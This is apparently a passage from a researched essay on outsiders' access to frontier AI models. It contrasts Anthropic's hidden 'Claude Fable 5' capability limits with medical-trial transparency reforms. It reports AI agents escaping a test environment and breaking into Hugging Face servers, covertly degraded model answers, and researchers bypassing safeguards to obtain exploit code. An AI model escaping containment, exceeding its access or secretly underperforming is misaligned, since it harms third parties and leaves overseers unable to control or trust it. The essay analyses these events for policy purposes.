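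Fable would still answer requests about developing frontier models, but less well. The 319-page system card's examples included building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage, which stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or making small changes to the model's parameters. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

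The card also gave a reason for the limits, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic worried that Fable would help other developers build models as risky as its own, possibly with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic thought the limits would stop the customers most willing to break them.

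Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open-weight models, called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its own best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage anyone else who tried, so its lead would grow. Howard's objection applies almost as well to the visible limits that followed, because it doesn't depend on secrecy.

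Anthropic backed down within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces the company's longer explanation. Anthropic said that users who can see when a limit applies can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible limit has to be broader and blocks more harmless requests. It said it had chosen hidden limits because it could aim them more narrowly and release the model sooner.

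Anthropic disclosed the limits itself, but deep in a very long document. Nobody outside the company had found them by testing the model, and it is unclear whether anyone would have.

### Why a hidden limit ruins an experiment

Suppose a researcher tests how well Fable can do AI research by giving it 100 tasks, of which it would normally solve 60. Suppose also that a limit applies to 20 of the 100 tasks, and that these 20 are no harder than the rest.

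If Fable openly refuses those 20 tasks, the researcher has 80 answers, of which about 48 are correct. The success rate is still 60%, and the paper can report that 20 tasks are missing. If Fable instead secretly does worse on those tasks and solves only four, the researcher reports a success rate of 52% on all 100. Even a careful replication will give roughly the same wrong number and seem to confirm it.

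The error also makes the model look safer. One of the main questions in Anthropic's risk reports is whether a model can speed up AI research, and an outsider who tested the public version of Fable in its first days would have underestimated its ability to do so.

People who used Fable only as a tool had a similar problem. If Fable deliberately wrote poor code for an experiment on a new training method, the method might fail because of the code, and the researcher might abandon a good idea. The researcher would have used another model if Fable had openly refused.

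The 0.03% figure is less reassuring for AI researchers than for other customers, because the limits applied to their subject. If 0.5% of all requests concerned model training, and all the hidden limits applied to those requests, 6% of them would have received a weakened answer. If Fable also gave poor answers 10% of the time normally and 80% of the time when limited, about a third of the poor answers these researchers received would have come from the limits, and the researchers could not have told which ones.

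Mowshowitz argued that hidden limits do harm far beyond the requests they affect. He thought that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive than leaving a large share of users to wonder whether Fable's answers had been limited. He otherwise largely sympathised with Anthropic and considered the matter mostly solved once the limits were visible.

Outsiders cannot check the 0.03% either. Only Anthropic has the logs, and the version with hidden limits existed for only a few days.

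### What stayed restricted

The reversal changed how Fable handled these requests but did not lift the restriction. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a classifier now screens requests for work on frontier model development. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers these requests instead, and the user sees a notice. Programs that use the API get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic wrote that the restriction should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests while the company improved the classifier.

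The revised card lists the replacement of the passage among its changes but doesn't include the original wording. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models that had the hidden limits, saying it was no longer relevant. The footnote is still relevant to anyone who wants to know how a model behaves when its developer has secretly made it underperform.

Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now test Fable in his own work and know whether it was restricting him. He still objected to the restriction, though he had expected something like it eventually. He wanted Anthropic to set up a programme that gives academics and non-profit researchers the model without these safeguards, since the company could check who they were. Readers of his post gave examples of the restriction's effects. One, who works on language models of genomes,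 would not even try Fable, and another said that a question about an obscure 2012 machine learning paper had triggered the classifier.

### A government order takes the model away from everyone

Outsiders lost all access to Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

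The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

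This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Independent researchers could not make their own comparison for 19 days because Fable was offline while the government and the company decided how serious the problem was.

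If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American academic would have kept access to the model while a foreign colleague in the same laboratory lost it. The order may also discourage testers. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in the safeguards, as outside testers are supposed to do, and everyone then lost access to the model. An academic whose project depends on a model might hesitate to report a similar flaw. Nobody has measured whether this happens, and measuring it would be difficult because there is no record of the reports that researchers decide not to write.

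Companies are only part of the problem. A policy that made Anthropic more generous to researchers would not have helped them between 12 June and 1 July.

### More capable models for selected organisations

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic chose because they defend important software. After the suspension, a set of American organisations regained access once the government approved it on 26 June. Anthropic was also starting a programme to give vetted users access to the model's biology abilities.

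These rules favour organisations that can put the model to good use over researchers who want to study it. METR and the UK AI Security Institute did get access to test the model for Anthropic, and the system card reports some of their findings. Other researchers could use only Fable, which passes the most dangerous questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, because of this, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Outsiders who test Fable's hacking ability are therefore mostly measuring Opus 4.8, an older model.

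One of Anthropic's biology exercises shows why access to AI models matters. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, but two of the three teams without one did better than all the specialist teams. Experts estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

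Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Mowshowitz read the same results and thought the model had probably crossed the line that the threshold was meant to represent. The exercise had only six teams, and all of them had the model, so the comparison with unaided work depends on experts' estimates. An independent group could narrow the disagreement by repeating the exercise with more teams, some of them without AI, but only if Anthropic gave it the model.

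### Retired models and results nobody can repeat

Developers also withdraw old models when better ones replace them. Nobody can then repeat published studies of the old model, though people who used it as a tool may welcome the replacement.

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code that many researchers had used in published papers. After researchers objected, OpenAI agreed to keep the model available for research. This let others try to reproduce those papers' results for a while longer, but OpenAI still decided whether the model would stay available.

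Losing access is less of a problem in medicine. Le Noury and colleagues could reanalyse Study 329 fourteen years after publication because the company still had the patients' records and the drug was still on sale. If a developer deletes a model or stops running it, other researchers can reread its saved answers but cannot run new tests on it. Suppose a 2026 paper finds that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, and a critic later thinks the wording of the prompts caused the effect. The critic can check this only on the original model, not on a newer one with a similar name.

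Some versions never reach the public. The version of o3 that scored 25% on FrontierMath was different from the one OpenAI later sold, so outsiders could not have repeated that test even at launch. Keeping old models available costs money, because the developer has to reserve computers for products that few customers want. A frozen copy that researchers could use on request, even if it ran slowly, would meet most of the need.

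### OpenAI dismisses three people who worked on safety

Researchers outside a company also depend on people inside it, who know which records exist and can explain them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

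About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

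Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that the IT department never removed it, although she asked it to when she no longer needed the access. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

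In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they wrote in the letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

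OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak and OpenAI might be describing the same act, since he could have told METR something that helped its investigation but broke a company rule. A company that lets evaluators see secret material needs its staff to follow rules about what they share. But if OpenAI's rules are so strict or unclear that an evaluator's official contact can lose his job over how he carries out that role, other staff will probably say as little as they can. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the three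 shared, what the rules said, and whether METR had permission to see the material.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI named METR among four organisations that would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. The letter also expressed the worry that staff had become afraid to speak, which is harder to check because such staff are unlikely to say so publicly.

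### The argument about the model access gap

Some people in AI safety think the gap in access to models between developers' staff and outsiders will become one of the field's most serious problems. They expect AI to do a growing share of research, including safety research. If only the companies have the best models, work by universities, non-profits and governments will fall behind. Outsiders will also be checking the companies' claims with worse tools, on models the companies have already replaced.

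The gap between insiders' and outsiders' models can grow even if the delay before public release stays the same. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every six months. With a three-month delay, outsiders' models can complete tasks about 71% as long as insiders' models can. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same delay leaves outsiders with models that can complete tasks only half as long. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a speed-up of this size is plausible.

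The security case for restricting access is strong in some areas. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from its owner as from an attacker, so a classifier that catches nearly all attackers will also stop many defenders and researchers. Anthropic deliberately blocks a wide range of requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. Mowshowitz adds that Fable realistically would not have been released without restrictions, so they arguably gave outsiders more access.

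This argument is weaker for the limits on AI development, which serve both safety and Anthropic's commercial lead, as did its redactions to METR's report. An article in Interconnects, the newsletter Lambert writes for, described the limits as an attempt to entrench the company's position. Mowshowitz suspected a mixture of safety and commercial motives and thought both legitimate. Vetting researchers would address much of the security concern, and Anthropic already vets outsiders for its hacking and biology programmes.

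Another reply is that refusals block little safety research in practice. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to Opus, but that figure covers all customers, and safety researchers ask about dangerous subjects more often than most customers do. Some safety researchers report finishing long projects on the inner workings of small models without a single refusal, while others, especially those whose experiments involve hacking, report frequent trouble. A survey that asked a defined group of safety researchers to log their refusals for a month would be inexpensive and much more informative.

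Even if refusals turn out to be rare, they are only part of the gap, because outsiders also cannot use models that a company has not released. Interconnects estimates that the model behind Fable was ready at least two months before the public could use it, though it calls the measure imperfect.

### How far open-weight models can fill the gap

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Researchers can also examine its internal workings (white-box access), retrain it, and keep an exact copy so that others can repeat their experiments years later. Open weights would have avoided most of the losses described above. Lambert concludes that AI needs a strong open ecosystem, though he has a stake in the argument because he builds such models. But an attacker can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

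Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, and companies' unreleased models are further ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed model on sale, and that companies typically release a model two months after finishing it. The open-weight model would then be about five months behind what the companies' own staff can use.

A lag of that size is a nuisance for someone who needs a research tool. Open-weight models are also useful for studying general questions, such as whether a published training method makes models more honest, but they are much less useful for checking a company's claims about its own product.

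| Safety claim | What an open-weight model can show |
|---|---|
| Models of about this ability give little help to someone making a weapon | A good deal, some months later, if an open model of similar ability exists |
| A published training method makes models less deceptive | Whether it works on the open model, which is some evidence about the closed one |
| Mythos 5 poses a very low risk of acting on harmful goals of its own | Almost nothing, because this depends on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 |
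| Fable 5's safeguards against hacking are extremely hard to break | Nothing, because the classifiers run on Anthropic's computers |
| The hidden limits affected about 0.03% of traffic | Nothing, because only Anthropic has the logs |

Two models with the same benchmark score can still behave very differently when their input gives no sign that they are being observed. Tests of an open-weight model might suggest what to look for in Claude, but researchers would still need to test Claude itself to find out whether it is safe, just as a doctor would want a trial of the statin that patients take, even if a different statin had already been tested.

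## Before-and-after studies of the remedies tried in medicine

Outsiders cannot check most claims about a closed AI model unless its developer cooperates. Medical researchers had much the same problem with company trials. Since about 2000, journals, legislators and regulators have tried several ways to make companies cooperate. Many of their rules took effect on a known date, so researchers can compare trials from before and after that date.

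Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because other things change over the same years. A comparison group that the rule did not cover would help separate the rule's effect from those other changes, but few of the studies below had one.

### Making sponsors register their trials

In 1997 Congress ordered a public register of clinical trials, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 1997 law covered only a small number of trials. Registration rose sharply when the editors of several leading medical journals jointly made it a condition of publication. From 2005 they would consider a new trial only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until September of that year to register.

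The editors' rule had no legal force, but a company that wants doctors to prescribe its drug needs good journals to publish its trials. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the register, counted 13,153 trials on it in May 2005 and 22,714 that October. It is hard to think of another cause for a 73% rise in five months. The growth also lasted. Gresham and colleagues found 6,314 registered trials that had started in 2004 and 10,412 that had started in 2007.

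In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register nearly all trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest phase. Sponsors also had to post a summary of the results on the register, generally within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. The government could fine them up to $10,000 a day for each trial. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed regulation settled most of the arguments in January 2017.

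### Heart trials stop showing benefits

The most striking numbers on registration come from government-funded trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute at more than $500,000 a year each.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
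|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| On the register before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Main outcome clearly identified in the paper | 23 | 25 |

Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators used to measure several outcomes and then present whichever turned out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to present those results instead, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the 57% for the earlier trials.

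Several other explanations are possible. A new drug is less likely to beat a good rival than a placebo, but about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Ordinary heart care improved, leaving less for any new treatment to add. The institute also became much more involved in designing and running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show registration caused the change.

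The main outcomes of the trials also changed. Going by the list in the paper, about half of the earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. Such measurements are easier to improve than survival, but this change does not account for the fall in the share of trials showing a benefit. Among trials whose main outcome was death, a heart attack or another illness, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit and only 1 of the 21 later ones did.

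A bigger problem is that the break comes at 2000, five years before the editors' rule and seven before the law. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so most of them probably registered when they were already running. Registering mid-trial could still stop investigators from choosing a new main outcome at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the start. Because every later trial registered and no earlier one did, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

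Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no link between such support and a successful result, but they had little chance of finding one, because only two of the later trials lacked company support and papers from before 2000 often did not mention it. Only 8% of the later trials succeeded, even though companies supported nearly all of them. A company that donates pills to a trial run by a government institute has little say over how the trial is designed or published. The low success rate therefore suggests that control over a trial matters more than a contribution to its costs, although a sample this small cannot prove it.

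### Drug trials before and after the 2007 law

Two studies compared company trials from before and after the 2007 law, using the same basic method as the audit of 74 antidepressant trials. Zou and colleagues studied neurological and psychiatric drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* covers heart disease and diabetes drugs that the agency approved in the same years.

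| | Neurology and psychiatry, before the law | After | Heart disease and diabetes, before the law | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 | 105 | 78 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Published | 90% | 100% | 89% | 97% |

In neurology and psychiatry, sponsors had posted results on the register for 10% of the trials from before the law and all of those from after it. Before the law, a positive trial was about 2.5 times as likely as any other to appear in a journal without a misleading interpretation. Afterwards it was 1.2 times as likely, and that remaining gap could be due to chance. In heart disease and diabetes, the share of published papers that agreed with the FDA's interpretation of the trial rose from 84% to 97%.

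These are large improvements, but companies may also have had fewer bad results to hide. The FDA judged 76% of the earlier heart and diabetes trials positive and 91% of the later ones. That leaves 25 disappointing trials from before the law and seven from after it, a small sample for learning how companies handle such results.

Both studies also cover only approved drugs, so they leave out all trials of drugs that companies abandoned after failed trials. For trials that finished before January 2017, the law did not require companies to post results if the product remained unapproved. The two studies therefore looked at the trials for which companies were under the most legal pressure to post results.

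### Did antidepressant publication improve?

Turner and colleagues' follow-up to their antidepressant audit had more mixed results. They used the same method on 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of those accurately. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs.

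The published benefit was still too large, but by less than before. The newer drugs had an effect size of 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals (0.2 is considered small). This exaggeration of 0.05 was half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. As a proportion of the FDA figure, it fell less, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs also looked less effective in the FDA's data.

The paper's list of trials gives some reason to think registration improved reporting. Of the 15 negative trials, eight had a number in a trial register, and journals accurately reported six of those eight but only one of the seven without a number. Five of those seven tested the same drug, vilazodone, in about 2,000 patients altogether, and none of the five appeared in a journal.

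This comparison is partly between companies, since four of the six accurately reported trials with a registration number were of another single drug, vortioxetine. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, with a median of around 440 patients. Large trials are harder to forget about and probably easier to publish, whatever they find. Publication improved, and registration probably helped, but four drugs are too few to show how much.

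### Journals that did not check the register

Registration prevents outcome switching only if somebody compares the finished paper with the original plan. In *COMPare*, a team at Oxford did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in the autumn of 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that lets investigators change their planned outcomes if they disclose the change.

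Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies between their planned and reported outcomes. On average, each paper reported about five new outcomes without saying they were new. The 87% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes trials that only left out or added minor outcomes. Investigators reported 76% of their planned main outcomes correctly. Most readers would care more about the 13 trials that left out at least one main outcome entirely.

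Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and 23 of the letters were published. The Lancet published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA published none. The New England Journal told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. It had the best record on main outcomes, reporting 96% of them correctly, so its editors may have thought the complaints minor. Another journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results, but readers could not check this without the full list of outcomes.

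COMPare measured how well journals were keeping their promises a decade after the editors' rule, with no earlier period for comparison. It also did not separate company trials from others. The editors had refused to publish unregistered trials, and registration takes only a few seconds to check. They had not taken on the hours of work needed to check whether a paper matched its register entry. Anyone who sets up a register of AI safety tests would need to pay somebody to do that work.

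### A reporting deadline without fines

The 2007 law also depended on someone checking compliance. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, used the register to find 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them. Including late postings, 64% had results, and 1,523 trials had none. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018.

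After adjusting for differences such as the type of trial and the sponsor's experience, the odds that a company posted its results on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. For example, if 30% of the other sponsors' trials met the deadline, odds three times as high would mean that 57% of company trials did. The US government had the worst record, with 31% of its trials on time. Sponsors that had registered many trials did far better than those that had registered few, so a lack of staff who know the rules may explain much of the problem.

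However, company trials that missed the deadline were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. DeVito and colleagues do not explain this. Universities may miss the deadline because they are disorganised and then report late, whereas companies that miss it may have decided not to report or gone out of business.

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. The FDA (2024) told campaigners who wanted it to be stricter that it preferred voluntary compliance because a fine requires it to prove the violation before a judge, and the sponsor can then appeal twice. Its staff must also check by hand, often in confidential files, whether the law covers a particular trial. The agency called its preliminary warning letters "very effective" and said that sponsors had resolved all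 five cases that had gone on to a formal notice. It declined to commit to sending 250 preliminary letters a year, although Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* notes that it agreed to make the letters public.

The FDA has since sent reminders, on 30 March 2026, to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It said that 29.6% of the trials very probably covered by the law had no results on the register. This is somewhat better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, though the two analyses may not have counted the same kinds of trial. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some may well do so, but the reminders also went to publicly funded researchers, and companies had the better reporting record in 2019.

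The FDA still rarely takes formal action. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary letters over 13 years, and eight formal notices, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. At that pace it would take more than 160 years to send a preliminary letter about each of the 3,000 trials. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the recipients of the notices, which are five companies, two doctors and a foundation. None is among the largest drug makers. Columbia Gorge News reported that none of the letters or notices had led to a fine. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

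The law also leaves out many trials. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 British university trials without results on the American register in October 2020. According to the tracking tool, the US law covered only four of them, although a court ruling that year extended the law to more of the older trials. Results missing from a register may still have been published in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on a register for only 46% of 1,091 trials, but journal articles for 69%.

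### JAMA demands an academic statistician

In July 2005, after several scandals over company data, JAMA began requiring a university statistician to analyse the raw data of any company-sponsored trial before the journal would publish it. According to Applied Clinical Trials, Catherine DeAngelis, then the editor, later explained that she could call the dean of the statistician's university if anyone questioned an analysis. No other major journal adopted the rule, and people in the field expected companies to submit their trials to other journals.

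They seem to have done so. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement*, counted randomised trials in JAMA for three years before and three years after the rule. They used two rival journals for comparison and included every trial for which a company had provided money, drugs or equipment.

| Journal | Company-supported trials before | After | Share of the journal's randomised trials before | After |
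|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 107 | 63 | 60% | 47% |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 155 | 196 | 60% | 71% |
| The Lancet | 106 | 129 | 53% | 61% |

The three journals together published slightly more company-supported trials after the rule than before it (388 compared with 368). If companies just moved their trials to other journals, readers of medical journals as a whole gained very little protection.

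The number of JAMA trials funded only by companies fell by a fifth, from 49 to 39, while the number with mixed funding, or with only free drugs or equipment from a company, fell much further, from 58 to 24. This does not fit a boycott, because academic statisticians usually analyse trials in the second group anyway, so the rule should hardly have affected them. Perhaps investigators misunderstood the rule, or JAMA's editors changed their preferences. JAMA told Wager and colleagues that it had no acceptance figures by funding source, so they could not tell whether companies had submitted fewer trials or the journal had rejected more.

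JAMA dropped the rule in 2013. Its new editor, Howard Bauchner, said that reporting standards had improved and that two years of the journal's own checks had found no "meaningful changes" after independent analysis. Those checks covered only trials that companies were willing to submit under the rule. Company statisticians may have been doing honest work all along, or companies with something to hide may have either stayed away or taken more care because they knew somebody would check.

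Critics had objected from the start that working at a university does not make someone impartial. *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* points out that academics have biases too and that regulators do not usually examine their work closely. An independent statistician also joins a trial too late to change an unfair dose or a badly chosen comparator.

### Opening the data

During the Tamiflu dispute, the European Medicines Agency released company study reports because researchers asked for them. In October 2016 it began publishing such reports without waiting for requests, for medicines whose makers had applied for approval since the start of 2015. A company can propose redactions, but the agency decides which to accept. This differs greatly from METR's work at Anthropic, where the company under review decided what the public could read. The European scheme has been fragile.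 The agency suspended most of it in late 2018, while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and began to restart it only in 2023.

Study reports contain a company's tables but usually omit each patient's data in a form that others can reanalyse. The Yale University Open Data Access project handles requests for those data. Its first case was a bone-growth protein that the device company Medtronic sold for spinal surgery. Medtronic paid for the project and provided its trial data, which Yale commissioned two teams to analyse separately. In 2013 both teams found that the protein had little or no meaningful advantage over an ordinary bone graft. One also concluded that early journal papers had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms. Johnson & Johnson joined the project in 2014 and let Yale decide who could use its trial data.

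Few researchers use these data to check companies' results. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2016 that three platforms, including Yale's, offered data from more than 3,000 trials, and that researchers had requested data from only about one in six of them. Most wanted to study new questions, and hardly any proposed to repeat the original analysis. A reanalysis takes months, and journal editors have little interest in one that confirms the original result.

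When researchers do check published analyses, they often find the calculations correct. In 2018, Florian Naudet and colleagues tried to reanalyse 37 trials from two journals that require authors to share data. They obtained the data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. However, repeating a published analysis would not reveal that the authors had switched outcomes. The researchers who reanalysed Study 329 found so much because they followed the original plan instead of the published paper.

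The evidence on data access therefore comes mostly from a few important cases. Access may also deter companies from distorting their results, because they know somebody could check, but no study seems to have measured this.

### Publishing payments to doctors

Since 2014 a public American database has listed most payments from drug and device companies to doctors, from research grants to free lunches. Disclosure is aimed more at prescribing than at research, and it seems to have done little. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues compared Maine and West Virginia, which had earlier disclosure laws, with similar states, and reported in 2012 that the laws had little or no effect on how often doctors prescribed expensive brands.

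Patients may not look at the payment data. In a national survey that Pham-Kanter and colleagues published in 2017, only about one person in eight knew that the information was public, and about one in twenty knew whether their own doctor had received anything. The database has been more useful to researchers, who can now check authors' declarations against it. A payment register for AI evaluators might be similarly useful, even if few members of the public used it.

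### Trials that companies had no reason to run

A government can pay for the comparisons that companies avoid, rather than police the companies' own trials. The best-known example is ALLHAT, a trial by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in more than 42,000 people with high blood pressure. It compared an old, cheap diuretic with three newer kinds of drug. Pfizer, which made two of the newer drugs, contributed money, but the institute ran the trial.

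The institute stopped testing one of Pfizer's drugs early, in 2000, because more of the people taking it were developing heart failure. The final results in 2002 showed that the other two newer drugs were no better than the diuretic at preventing heart attacks. Kaplan and Irvin count ALLHAT, which also tested a statin, as three trials without a significant benefit. Such results are still useful, because a doctor who learns that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one can change what patients take. A company selling the expensive drug would have had little reason to find this out.

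The National Institute of Mental Health did something similar for schizophrenia, where company trials had tended to favour the sponsor's drug. Its trial of about 1,500 patients, published in 2005, found that an older drug, perphenazine, worked about as well as most of the newer ones. Neither trial needed any rule about companies' conduct. But large public trials take years and are expensive, and there will never be enough to cover every drug.

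### The regulator's own analysis

The FDA gets involved long before a company asks for approval. A company must send the agency a trial's protocol before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days in which to stop the trial. Before the large trials that will support approval, the company and the agency usually meet to discuss doses, outcomes and the number of patients. The company can also ask the agency to agree in writing that a particular design and analysis would be acceptable.

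When the company applies for approval, FDA statisticians repeat the planned analysis on the raw data and try other analyses, and inspectors visit some of the hospitals to check the data against medical records. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that this process leaves less room for manipulating an analysis than publication in a journal does.

Nobody can compare approvals with and without this kind of review in the same period, but a change in American law allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Until 1962, companies had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. The FDA then arranged a review of the products it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged about three in ten of them ineffective (1,051 of 3,443). Some of the companies presumably believed their products worked but had never been required to check.

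The FDA's review has clear limits. A new drug usually only has to beat a placebo, not the best existing treatment, and a company can satisfy the agency and still mislead doctors in a journal. The amount of evidence behind approvals also seems to be shrinking. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024. Since 2017, approvals have most often rested on a single study, and companies have sponsored a growing share of the studies. Sponsors took more than a year, on average, to post their results.

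### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how good the evidence is that they made the information about drugs more reliable.

| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Main reason for doubt | What happened to sponsors who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own analysis | Strong | No clean comparison with a period without it | They could not sell the drug |
| Publicly funded comparative trials | Strong, for the few questions they cover | Very few trials | Companies did not need to agree |
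| Registration | Strong that sponsors registered; moderate that publication became more honest | Few negative trials after 2007; other changes at the same time | Leading journals rejected the trial |
| A legal deadline for results | Moderate | Over a third of due trials had no results in 2019 | Usually nothing |
| Access to study reports and patient data | A few persuasive cases | Researchers seldom check results | It depended on the company or the European regulator |
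| Letters to journals about switched outcomes | Weak | Journals rejected most of them | Usually nothing |
| Publishing payments to doctors | Weak | Little measured effect on prescribing | Possible fines |
| An academic statistician | Weak | Trials apparently moved to other journals | One journal rejected the trial |

Registration and results reporting worked well only where a sponsor stood to lose something. Zou and colleagues found results on the register for every trial they examined from after the 2007 law, whereas DeVito and colleagues found them for only 64% of all trials whose results were due. The same law covered both groups, but companies in the first were seeking FDA approval and had to certify to the agency that they had complied. Many sponsors in the second group wanted nothing from the FDA and had never heard of anyone paying a fine. Experience also explains some of the difference,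 since companies that win approval tend to run many trials.

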